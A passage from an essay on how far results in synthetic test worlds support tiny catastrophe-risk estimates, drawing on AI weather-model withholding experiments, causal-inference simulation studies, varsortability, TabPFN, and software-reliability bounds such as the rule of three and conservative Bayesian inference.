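Such equations magnify small differences. If the population starts at exactly 0.15, the forecaster's equation gives 0.92 after eight steps, while the true value is 0.33. Forecasters usually handle this sensitivity by giving probabilities. Suppose this one knows the starting value only to within 0.0001 and runs the equation from many points in that range. After eight steps the results lie between 0.90 and 0.94, so the forecaster is confident that the population will be near its maximum. The true equation, started from the same range, gives values between 0.30 and 0.36, to which the forecaster has given no probability.

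Frigg and colleagues conclude that probabilities can account for uncertainty about the starting point when the model is perfect, but not for an error in the model's structure. They argue that even the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's ability to make predictions useful for decisions. If that were true in general, success in a test world would hardly ever carry over to reality, since every model of nature has some structural error.

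In *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016), the philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that the example does not support such a general conclusion. Whether a small structural error ruins a prediction depends on the model, the quantity being predicted and how far ahead the prediction extends, so critics have to make the case for each model separately.

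The fish pond example supports this reply. In the long run, the population exceeds 0.9 for 20.5 per cent of the time under the forecaster's equation and about 20.3 per cent under the true one. The small error in the forecaster's equation ruins the forecast for the eighth step but hardly affects this long-run frequency. A yearly probability of catastrophe is more like that frequency than like a forecast for one particular step, so the example gives less reason to despair about risk estimates than it first seems to.

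However, long-run frequencies are not always so robust. The two flood worlds look much alike over a century, yet their risks for the same wall differ about 25-fold. How closely two models match on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how much they differ in the tail. A tester can measure this difference for a particular question by altering the model in several plausible ways and recalculating the answer. A large change in the answer is a good reason not to certify the estimate, while a small change shows only that the estimate is robust to the alterations the tester tried.

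### Cyclones withheld from training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) varied the AI's training data but not the weather. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on records from 1979 to 2015 and tested them on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. They trained one version on all the data and another on data with no cyclones of Category 3 or above anywhere in the tropics. Removing those cyclones meant discarding a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version on a dataset that was cut by the same amount but kept every strong cyclone. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

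Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, and by the study's definition a Category 5 storm has a central pressure below 970 hectopascals. The training data for the version without strong cyclones included no tropical pressures below 988, and its forecasts barely went below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in that data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, with no indication that the forecast was wrong. The control version did about as well as the one trained on all the data, so having less data in general does not explain these errors.

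The usual scores would not have revealed the problem, because the version without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather and weaker cyclones. A developer who relied on those scores would have passed a model that consistently missed the most dangerous storms.

The model could learn about strong cyclones in one ocean from those in another. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, removing strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. Both predicted that Category 5 storms in the missing region would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals, though they were generally less accurate than the version trained on all the data. The version without the Pacific storms was as accurate as the full-data version on 3 of the 13 Pacific cyclones. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though some had equally low pressure. They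 draw their energy from a different process and have a different relation between pressure and wind.

A follow-up study of real rainfall supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It brought an average of 60 millimetres of rain to the area in 12 hours, while the most in the AI models' training data for that area was 33. Two models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The training data included storms of the same type elsewhere with at least as much rain. Sun and colleagues found evidence that the models had learned from those storms, but none that they had extrapolated from weaker ones. Retraining the models from scratch without the storms from elsewhere would have been a more direct test, but it was too expensive.

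AI cyclone forecasts are now very good in ordinary use. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model whose forecasts for 2023 to 2025 were on average as accurate as the leading alternatives' forecasts issued at least a day later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three other recent models on 178 cyclones and found improvements in several respects. These results don't conflict with the withholding experiment, because the models were trained on decades of weather that included many strong cyclones. The evidence is less favourable for events beyond the record, where AI models did worse than physics-based ones in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

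The experiment also bears on Paciorek and Cooley's test of extreme value methods, which used 10,560 years of weather simulated by an AI model. Sun and colleagues warn that long runs of such models may contain no reliable information about events stronger than those in the training data. They call this speculative, and it may apply less to rainfall than to cyclones. If they are right, the 1-in-10,000-year rainfall in those runs could be a poor estimate for the real United States, but it is still a valid known answer for testing a statistical method.

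### Unknown to the estimator but not to the tester

Withholding experiments come closer than any other test so far to the sceptic's main worry, that an estimator will meet a mechanism it has never encountered. In Mayo's terms, they are severe tests of the claim that an estimator can cope with what it hasn't seen. But the tester knows which mechanism is missing, and that knowledge shapes the test in ways nobody could reproduce for a mechanism that is truly unknown.

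Testers can withhold only mechanisms they know about, and these may not be representative of the unknown ones. Suppose a tester trains an estimator ten times, each time withholding a different one of ten known mechanisms, and it passes every test. If an unknown mechanism were a random draw from the same pool, ten passes would put the estimator's failure rate below 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. But people discovered the known mechanisms because these had caused harm before or because someone could see how they might. Unnoticed mechanisms are probably rarer, or harder to recognise from the available data, and an estimator is likely to do worse on them.

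The tester's knowledge also affects which data the estimator receives. An estimator trained only on valleys without dams might still react to a dam in a survey, but the survey includes the dam only because someone knew that walls holding back water are worth recording. Nobody knows what to record for an unknown mechanism. Without the relevant record, the two-worlds argument applies and no estimator could do well.

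Failures are easier to interpret. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones could not predict them, even though its training data included many weaker cyclones, which work by the same physics. That version is unlikely to handle a kind of storm that was entirely absent from its training data. The defenders' argument that reality is at least as hard as the test seems reasonable for this type of model, but it would not apply to one that calculates storms from physical laws.

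A more realistic aim is to test whether an estimator gives a warning when its assumptions fail. A tester can withhold a mechanism from the estimator, include it in the new data, and check whether the estimator's intervals widen or an alarm goes off. For Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, the tester would run the slot machine with a hidden pattern or a fault that is not on the agent's list, and count how often the agent is confident and wrong. Such tests could rule out estimators that fail without warning, as FourCastNet did with Hurricane Lee, but only for mechanisms that leave some sign in the data before the catastrophe.

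## Whether results in synthetic worlds predict results on real data

Transfer is the degree to which results in test worlds predict results on real data. Researchers can measure it in fields where the real answers eventually arrive. The record is mixed, and much depends on which property of an estimator one is trying to predict. If transfer were always high, sceptics would need a special reason to doubt it for catastrophes, whereas test worlds would be useful only for finding coding errors if it were always low.

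### A job-training trial with a known answer

In the mid-1970s, a US programme called the National Supported Work Demonstration gave work experience to disadvantaged people, including ex-convicts and school drop-outs. It selected participants at random from those eligible, so the difference in later earnings between those selected and those left out was a fair estimate of its effect. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used this trial to test the methods economists use when there is no trial. He replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys, who differed from the participants in many ways that the methods were meant to correct for. Very few of the methods came close to the trial's estimate.

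Economists often choose between such methods by simulation. Some recommend fitting the simulation to the dataset being studied, because they expect the method that works best on a close imitation of the data to work best on the data itself. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, tested this idea on LaLonde's data with two kinds of simulation. The "placebo" kind labels some people who never joined the programme as participants, choosing mostly those who resemble the real ones. The true effect of this imaginary programme is zero. The "structured" kind fits a statistical distribution to each variable and draws artificial people from the fitted distributions, so the true effect can be calculated from them.

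The team drew 1,000 samples from the real data and measured how far the estimates from seven methods were from the trial's answer. They then ran both kinds of simulation 1,000 times on each sample and used each kind to choose a method. They compared these choices with choosing at random and choosing with the bootstrap, which resamples the original data.

The trial's answer of $1,794 a year was an estimate, so they repeated the exercise with the trial's control group in place of the participants. Those men never joined the programme, so its true effect on them was exactly zero. A third test used a population built so that the recorded characteristics accounted for all the relevant differences between the groups. The table shows how much worse the chosen method was, on average, than the best of the seven.

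| | Placebo simulation | Structured simulation | Bootstrap | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, participants | 3,067% | 3,766% | 1,000% | 1,184% |
| Bias, control group | 30% | 42% | 10% | 19% |
| Bias, constructed population | 594% | 670% | 972% | 522% |
| Mean squared error, participants | 18% | 16% | 8% | 142% |
| Mean squared error, control group | 23% | 32% | 17% | 94% |
| Mean squared error, constructed population | 260% | 90% | 276% | 683% |

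The percentages in the first row are large because the best method's bias was only $16. Using the placebo simulation to choose a method added about $490 to that on average, and choosing at random added about $190. Neither simulation beat random choice on bias in any of the three tests. Both did much better on mean squared error, which combines bias with scatter, because they reproduced the scatter well. But the bootstrap also reproduces scatter, requires far fewer design choices, and did better than both simulations in two of the three tests.

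Advani and colleagues use an invented example to explain how a simulation that looks faithful to the real data can mislead. In the example, earnings vary more among participants than among other people, enough that a flexible method beats simple regression. The placebo simulation makes its imitation participants out of non-participants, so the extra variation disappears and regression looks better. The placebo simulation picked the better of the two methods 1.9 per cent of the time and the structured simulation 3.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random. Without the extra variation, the simulations picked the better method 97.6 and 100 per cent of the time. The example shows that one missing feature can make a simulation almost always wrong, but it was designed to bring out this fault, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

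The same thing can happen with floods. Suppose a hydrologist has a century of levels from the heavier-tailed river, fits an exponential distribution to them, and tests the exponential formula on data simulated from that distribution. The formula passes, even though it badly underestimates the risk of extreme floods on the actual river. The simulation shows roughly how much the formula's estimates vary, because the record contains information about ordinary variation, but it misses the bias, which comes from a part of the distribution that the record hardly covers.

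### Simulators that learn from real data

Later researchers have tried to make the imitations more faithful with neural networks. One result is RealCause, the program whose errors Poinsot and colleagues found to be unstable. Neal, Huang and Raghupathi (2020) built it by keeping real people's recorded characteristics, such as age and education, and training networks to learn who received a treatment and what outcomes followed. The networks can generate an outcome for each person with and without the treatment, so the true effect in the imitation is known. Users can also change the size of the effect, how much it varies between people and how similar the treated and untreated groups are.

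Neal and colleagues checked whether statistical tests could distinguish the generated data from the real data. Mostly they could not, although two tests clearly rejected the imitation of one version of LaLonde's data. The tests were not very demanding, however. For another version, even a crude linear imitation passed all ten tests reported for it at the usual 5 per cent level.

A stricter test would not solve the main problem, because real data contain only one outcome for each person. RealCause assumes that the recorded characteristics explain all the relevant differences between treated and untreated people. If that is false, its simulated data can match the real data perfectly and still have the wrong treatment effect. Similarly, a flood simulator can match a century of water levels perfectly and still give the wrong probability of extreme floods.

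*Validating Causal Inference Methods* (Parikh, Varjao and colleagues, 2022) presents Credence, a program that learns to generate synthetic data resembling a real dataset. The user chooses the treatment effect and the amount of hidden bias, and the program matches the real data as closely as those choices allow. Different choices produce test worlds that all resemble the same dataset but have different true answers. Its developers suggest searching for the worst case among the plausible choices and picking the method that does best there.

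The Credence paper tested the method on two invented worlds and on data from two real trials. In the invented worlds, Credence's ranking of the methods roughly matched their true ranking when the user's choices were broadly right. On LaLonde's data, its rankings also largely agreed with those based on the trial. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the methods' average errors against the trial were all very similar, so there was little difference to rank.

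The other trial was Project STAR, which randomly assigned schoolchildren in Tennessee to small or regular classes. Credence learned from non-randomised data on comparison schools, with hidden bias set to zero. Most methods had negligible bias in the worlds it generated, but the estimates from the non-randomised data differed significantly from the trial's result. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the trial's schools may not have been typical. Hidden bias in the comparison data could also explain the difference, but the simulation could not reveal it because the zero setting excluded hidden bias from the generated worlds.

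In *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference*, Xu (2026) compared two newer simulators. One used the language model GPT-2 to generate people's characteristics, and the other used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce data that another cannot distinguish from the original. Separate models then supplied the treatments and outcomes. The table shows the bias of four standard methods in the population that supplied the training data and in each simulator.

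| Method | Original population | Language-model simulator | GAN simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse weighting | −0.0012 | −0.0029 | −0.1025 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 0.0243 | 0.0202 | −0.0808 |
| Augmented inverse weighting | −0.0263 | −0.0302 | −0.1275 |
| Outcome regression | −0.0343 | −0.0375 | −0.1343 |

The population in the first column, which Xu calls "real", appears to have come from Xu's own program, so the comparison is between two simulations. It still shows how much the choice of simulator matters. The language-model simulator's estimates of all four biases were within 0.005, whereas the GAN's were all about 0.10 too low, which suggests that one fault caused all four errors.

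Despite this, the GAN was a reasonable guide to which methods were better. Across five settings, it correctly identified the method with the smaller error in 23 of 30 pairs, compared with 26 for the language-model simulator. That may be good enough for choosing between estimators, but certifying one requires knowing the size of its error, which the GAN failed to predict.

### Clues that give away the answer

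Transfer can also fail because simulated data contain clues that real data lack. Causal discovery algorithms try to work out from a table of measurements which variables influence which. Researchers usually test these algorithms on simulated networks, and by the late 2010s some new ones were doing remarkably well. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) traced this success to a simple clue in the simulated data.

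Suppose four variables form a causal chain, and each is 1.5 times the previous one plus random noise with a variance of 1. If the first variable also has a variance of 1, the four variances are 1, 3.25, 8.3 and 19.7. An algorithm can then recover the causal order just by sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance. Most published simulations draw effect strengths at random, but variance still tends to build up because each variable inherits variation from all the variables that affect it.

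Reisach and colleagues used a score they call varsortability to measure how well variance reveals causal order. It is the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, so 1 means that sorting by variance works perfectly and 0.5 is what chance would give. Typical simulated networks averaged above 0.94. Rescaling every variable to have the same variance lowers the score to exactly 0.5. The score on a real protein-signalling dataset was 0.57.

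The leading algorithms depended heavily on this clue. NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM were excellent on the raw simulated data but far worse after rescaling, even though rescaling doesn't change what causes what. Switching from kilograms to grams, for example, only multiplies a variance by a million. A deliberately simple method, which sorts variables by variance and then runs ordinary regressions, matched both algorithms on the raw data.

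The clue was also strong in simulations with non-linear effects. The team scored an even cruder method, which only sorts variables by variance, by counting the interventions whose effects it would get wrong. Once the variables are rescaled, this method can do no better than ordering them at random.

| Type of simulated network | Average errors, sorted by variance | Average errors, random order |
|---|---|---|
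| Random, sparse | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| Random, dense | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| Hub-based, sparse | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| Hub-based, dense | 7.6 | 59.5 |

Rescaling leaves some clues about causal direction. In the four-variable chain, the correlations between neighbours are 0.83, 0.94 and 0.97 whatever the units, so an algorithm will still beat chance by guessing that causes run in the direction of rising correlation. On the protein data, no algorithm was consistently best, with or without rescaling.

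Tests of risk estimators can contain similar clues. In both flood worlds, the tester set the wall's height so that the true risk was 1 in 10,000. An estimator that ignored the record and always gave "1 in 10,000" would have been exactly right in both. The tester can easily remove this clue by varying the true risk, but others may be harder to notice, especially if an AI model has trained on millions of worlds from the same generator. Here, too, simple baselines help reveal such clues. If an estimator that ignores most of the data does as well as a sophisticated one, the test probably measures something other than skill at estimating risk.

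### A model trained on invented tables

The strongest evidence that skill can transfer from synthetic to real data comes from TabPFN, a neural network that fills in missing answers in tables, such as which patients in a dataset have a disease. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained it on roughly 100 million synthetic tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025).

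To make each table, their program draws a random network of causes and effects, assigns random functions to the links and generates rows of data. It then picks some variables as inputs and one as the answer. TabPFN receives the inputs for every row but only some of the answers, and it learns to predict the rest. Given a real table with some known answers, the trained model predicts the others without further training.

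TabPFN worked very well on real tables. Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 29 real datasets where the answer was a category and 28 where it was a number, with up to 10,000 rows each. On the category datasets, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest existing methods did after four hours of tuning. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

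TabPFN learned from tables generated by a program, with none supplied by a hospital or bank, yet what it learned was useful for both. This is strong evidence that success in synthetic worlds can be informative about reality. The result fits Goldblum and colleagues' finding that real datasets share a lot of structure. It also bears on Scientist AI, because TabPFN does something close to what the Predictor *Q* should do. The program that generates the tables acts as a prior, and the network learns to approximate the predictions of the resulting posterior.

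However, people had to check TabPFN against real answers to learn that it transfers to real data. Its developers also used a separate collection of real datasets to make design choices before the final test. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) later improved its predictions by training it further on real tables, which suggests that the synthetic tables had left out something useful. TabPFN is also a well-known success, and people are less likely to hear about synthetic training that failed.

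The tests also barely measure how well a model estimates the risk of rare events, because a model that treated a 1-in-10,000 event as impossible would lose almost no accuracy. TabPFN could therefore have achieved its results with either good or terrible estimates of such risks.

### Choosing worlds and sharing them

Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, point out that a test world can be realistic without being relevant. For example, a simulation based on one real river may be a poor guide to how an estimator will perform on the rivers where people will use it. In past studies that based simulations on real data, researchers almost always used just one or two datasets and rarely explained why they chose them.

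Sauer and colleagues recommend naming a database, setting rules for which datasets to include and building a separate test world from each dataset. For floods, that might mean building one world for each river with at least 80 years of records, 200 in all, instead of a single world from a convenient river. This would show how much an estimator's performance varies between rivers and which features of a river make the estimator fail.

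They also warn that these tests can be circular. A researcher who builds a test world from a real dataset has to estimate the true answer from that dataset, and may do so with one of the methods under test. If a hydrologist uses the exponential formula to set the tails of all 200 worlds, the exponential formula will do very well in them. A partial remedy is to estimate the answer with all the competing methods and combine the results. This avoids favouring one method, but it doesn't help if they all share the same error.

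Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2026), like Gentzel and colleagues, note in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* that the people who invent a method usually design its test. To address this, they propose a permanent public collection of test worlds for each type of problem. Anyone who invents a method would run it on every test world in the collection, and anyone who adds a test world would run all the existing methods on it. Old results would stay available, so each new study would add to the evidence.

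The prototype benchmark uses four sets of test worlds from earlier studies to compare methods that correct for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish striking results over dull ones. One fairly new method, p-uniform*, performed about as well as similar methods in two of the sets but behaved erratically in the other two, apparently because some simulated literatures contained few or no statistically non-significant results. Someone who tested it on only one of the first two sets would have missed this. One of the benchmark's creators also co-developed RoBMA, a method that stood out on one of the new scores, but other researchers designed all the test worlds.

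Bartoš and colleagues suggest that people choosing a method separate what they can observe from what stays unknown. A hydrologist knows how long a river's record is, so she can look up results for synthetic worlds with records that long. She doesn't know the shape of the tail beyond the record, so she should check the estimator across all the plausible shapes. She doesn't need to know which shape is right if the estimator passes for all of them, but if it passes for only some, she needs evidence about the river to narrow them down.

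This is a sensible way to use test worlds, and it shows which missing facts matter most. But Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusions depend on the chosen scenarios, and that developers may tune methods to do well on the overall ranking. Adding worlds helps most when people choose worlds that existing methods might fail on, or when real cases reveal a problem that the collection doesn't cover.

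### From ordinary cases to the tail

Nearly all this evidence concerns average performance on ordinary cases. Simulators that learn from data are probably least reliable for rare, extreme events. Sauer and colleagues note that when an outcome is rare enough to be missing from a dataset, the usual estimate of its probability is zero, so it never occurs in the simulation. For example, a simulator that resamples a century of water levels with no 1-in-10,000-year flood can run for a million simulated years without producing one.

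More flexible simulators have a subtler version of this problem. Xu shows mathematically that when a model learns to predict outcomes, an error in its estimate of a treatment's effect counts in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of similar people who received the treatment. The same formula applies to any condition that some cases have and others lack. Suppose a model is wrong by 50 percentage points about how much a condition raises the chance of harm. If half of all cases have the condition, the mistake adds 0.0625 to the average squared error. If 1 case in 10,000 has it, the mistake adds 0.000025. Training therefore pushes 2,500 times less strongly toward correcting the mistake in the rare case, even though that case may be the one that leads to a catastrophe.

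LaLonde's data give some reason to doubt that an estimator whose simulated results transfer well to real data for common events will also transfer well for rare ones. With the same methods and the same people, simulations predicted scatter well but bias badly. Resampling ordinary data reveals scatter by showing how much the estimates vary, but bias depends on things the data leave out. A century of water levels contains about ten 1-in-10-year floods, enough to reveal a large bias in estimates at that level, but usually no 1-in-10,000-year flood.

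Engineers can test directly whether an estimator that works in synthetic worlds also works on real data if they have enough similar cases. Suppose 1,000 rivers each have a century of records. The estimator uses the first 50 years of each record to calculate that river's 1-in-10,000-year level, and the engineers then count the floods that exceed those levels in the next 50. Over the combined 50,000 years of observations, they should see about 5 such floods if the levels are right, and about 50 if they are really 1-in-1,000-year levels. Neighbouring rivers often flood together, which makes the count less reliable, but a tenfold error would still be hard to miss if the rivers were spread widely enough.

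If the estimator had also passed in simulation, this would be evidence that its simulated results transfer to the tail, but only for rivers as a group. Suppose five of the 1,000 valleys contained an old dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year. The later records would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including a collapse, so the estimator could pass the pooled test and still be badly wrong about those five valleys.

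Language models allow a similar test across thousands of prompts. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no such group of cases to pool. Someone who expects good simulated results to transfer to such a catastrophe has to argue that it is similar enough to floods, model outputs or another problem where people have been able to check whether they do.

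## How far a pass can support a very small probability

An argument that a new catastrophe resembles something testable is rarely certain, so the reader has to judge how much confidence in the estimator a pass adds and whether that is enough. Smaller estimated probabilities require more confidence, because even a slight chance that the estimator is wrong can be larger than the estimate.

### Updating on passes

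Suppose a reader gives even odds that an estimator is sound, meaning that its error stays within the limit for the real catastrophe as well as for the test worlds. Suppose also that a sound estimator passes a test 95 per cent of the time, since an unlucky record can mislead any method, and that a defective one passes 50 per cent of the time. After one pass, the chance that the estimator is sound is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or about 66 per cent. After a failure, it would be about 9 per cent.

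Each pass multiplies the odds that the estimator is sound by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Ten further passes bring them to 1.9¹¹, about 1,165 to 1, so the reader can be 99.9 per cent confident. But the passes must be independent, so that each test gives a defective estimator a new chance to fail. If the eleven worlds are so alike that a defect shows up in all of them or none, eleven passes provide little more evidence than one.

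The 50 per cent figure depends on the severity of the test, and for some defects no available test is severe at all. For example, an estimator that can't handle burst dams passes rain-only tests 95 per cent of the time, the same rate as a sound one. As in the two-worlds argument, passing is therefore no evidence of soundness. Each pass multiplies the odds by 1, so the reader who started at 50 per cent is still at 50 per cent after a million passes.

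A realistic reader would worry about both kinds of defect. Suppose the estimator has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, a 40 per cent chance of having an ordinary defect and a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden one that no test world can reveal. Eleven passes almost rule out an ordinary defect, leaving an 83 per cent chance that the estimator is sound and a 17 per cent chance that it has a hidden defect. Further passes can't improve on that. The chance of a hidden defect has risen from 10 per cent because the passes are evidence against an ordinary defect but not against a hidden one.

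### A rule of three for worlds

With random sampling, a tester would not have to guess how often defective estimators pass. Let *f* be the share of worlds in some population where the estimator fails. If the tester draws *n* worlds at random, the chance that the estimator passes in all of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the tester draws 300 worlds and the estimator passes in all of them, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in at most about 1 per cent of the population. If the real world were another random draw from that population, the same limit would apply to the estimator's chance of failing there.

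The rule doesn't require a list of possible defects, but it requires the sampling premise. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) discusses the same premise for nuclear protection software. This software has to shut down a reactor when something goes wrong, and engineers test it on simulated incidents. The relevant safety standard assumes, among other things, that the tests have the same distribution as the incidents the software will encounter in use.

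Bishop and Povyakalo work out what happens if the mix of tests doesn't match the mix of real incidents. In their example, software passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of incident, with six tests in the rarest class. If the mix is right, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. But if the rarest class makes up 10.2 per cent of real incidents instead of 0.2 per cent, the limit rises to about 1 in 25, because six passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent in that class. Adding 300 tests of that class would lower the limit to about 1 in 450.

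That remedy isn't available for a mechanism nobody has thought of. Suppose no test world includes such a mechanism, and there is a 10 per cent chance that one governs the real catastrophe. By the same reasoning, 300 passes limit the estimator's chance of failing in reality to about 11 per cent, and even three million passes can't bring the limit below 10 per cent.

For floods, a tester could come close to satisfying the premise by drawing rivers at random from a national register and building a test world from each, though she would still have to choose the tails of the flood distributions. An unprecedented catastrophe has no register to draw from, and the tester's program didn't generate the real world. Defenders who cite the rule of three for such a catastrophe are therefore assuming that the real world can be treated as a random draw from the same source as the test worlds, which sceptics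 deny.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a small chance of a defect matters a great deal when the estimate is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

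Suppose an estimator puts a risk at 1 in a million, the reader is 99 per cent confident in that estimate, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the estimate were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.99 in a million plus 10 in a million, or about 11 in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of error. If the estimator had said 1 in a billion, the overall risk would still be about 10 in a million.

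By the same formula, a reader who saw eleven passes and had only ordinary defects to worry about would put the total just under 2 in a million. If there is a 17 per cent chance of a hidden defect, the total is about 168 in a million, however many more tests the estimator passes.

The chance of error is rarely negligible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction is a crude measure, since some retractions are for misconduct and many flawed papers are never retracted. The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, is a more direct example. One influential analysis put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, but the argument took about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step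 would give a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument was flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have survived to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still very low.

Some estimates are so small that what matters is the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be nearly that confident that a chain of physical reasoning is correct.

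Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors in its background theory, its model of the particular system and its calculations. Tests with known answers are good at finding calculation errors. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in a million, but has a 1 in 100 chance of a calculation error, a 1 in 100 chance of an inadequate model and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a faulty theory. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 whenever any of these is wrong, the overall estimate is about 22 in a million. Tests that rule out calculation errors completely lower it to about 12 in a million. That is a worthwhile gain, but lowering the estimate much further would take evidence about the model.

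Ord and colleagues accept that an error in estimating an ordinary probability could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But an estimate of 1 in a billion has very little room below it, so almost any plausible alternative raises the total. They also address the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel.

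The weakest part of the method is P(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit this is the hardest term to estimate, and tests of the estimator provide no information about it. A long record without a catastrophe can help estimate it, but a new technology has no such record. Independent arguments can also reduce the total risk estimate. If two arguments for the same estimate each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Two estimators tested in the same worlds would not be independent if both overlook the same mechanism.

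### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software can use conservative Bayesian inference when they can't justify a full prior distribution. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ask an assessor only for beliefs she can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the software fails less than once in 2,000 uses. Many prior distributions fit that belief, so the assessor updates all of them on the test results and reports the most pessimistic answer.

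In the worst case before any tests, the software fails exactly once in 2,000 uses if the assessor is right and every time if she is wrong. If *y* is the claimed failure rate and *x* is the probability that she is wrong, the chance of failure on each use is *x* + *y* − *xy*. This is Ord's formula with P(*X* | not *A*) set to 1. It is very conservative, since an assessor would need 99.91 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 to put the chance of failure below 1 in 1,000.

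Passing the tests helps because it rules out software that always fails. The worst case is then a failure rate low enough for the software to pass but high enough to cause harm later. The same method applies to estimators if each world is treated as one use of the software and each error outside the limit as a failure. The table applies Bishop and colleagues' figures in this way to show the worst-case chance that the estimator fails in the next world, for an assessor who began with 90 or 99 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 world in 2,000.

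| Passes without a failure | Prior confidence 90% | Prior confidence 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 50 | 1 in 780 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten passes. After that, the figures approach 1 in 2,000 but cannot fall below it, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower rates. Bishop and colleagues show that this limit disappears if she assigns some probability to the software being perfect. That can be reasonable for a very simple program, but not for an estimator that has to work in every possible world, since every computable method fails in some of them.

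The amount of testing required depends heavily on those prior beliefs. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how far driverless cars must go without a fatal accident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The rule of three gives 275 million miles. Conservative Bayesian inference gives 69 million if the assessor was already 90 per cent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if she was only 10 per cent confident. To justify the lower mileage, an assessor therefore has to defend the 90 per cent, which is much easier to discuss openly than an entire prior distribution.

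A prior that looks neutral can produce high confidence from relatively few tests. If an assessor gives equal weight to every failure rate from 0 to 1, software that passes 4,602 tests has a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46 uses correctly. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only the total weight that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst-case distribution of weight within each range. Supporting the same claim then required between 39,000 and 47,000 tests, depending on where they divided the ranges. They also stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, so an assessor has to find the worst case again for each new claim.

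All these figures assume that the tests are independent and represent real use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for doubt about independence. If an assessor suspects that the results are linked, a very long run of passes starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the checking missed failures. In the worst case, her confidence rises at first and then falls as more passes come in. A real chance that the software is perfect prevents this fall, but her confidence still can't stay above a certain level. With a 70 per cent chance of perfection and a 10 per cent chance of linked results, that level is about 88 per cent. This limit has the same cause as the one for hidden defects, since in both cases bad software passes as often as good software.

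### From the tested place to the untested one

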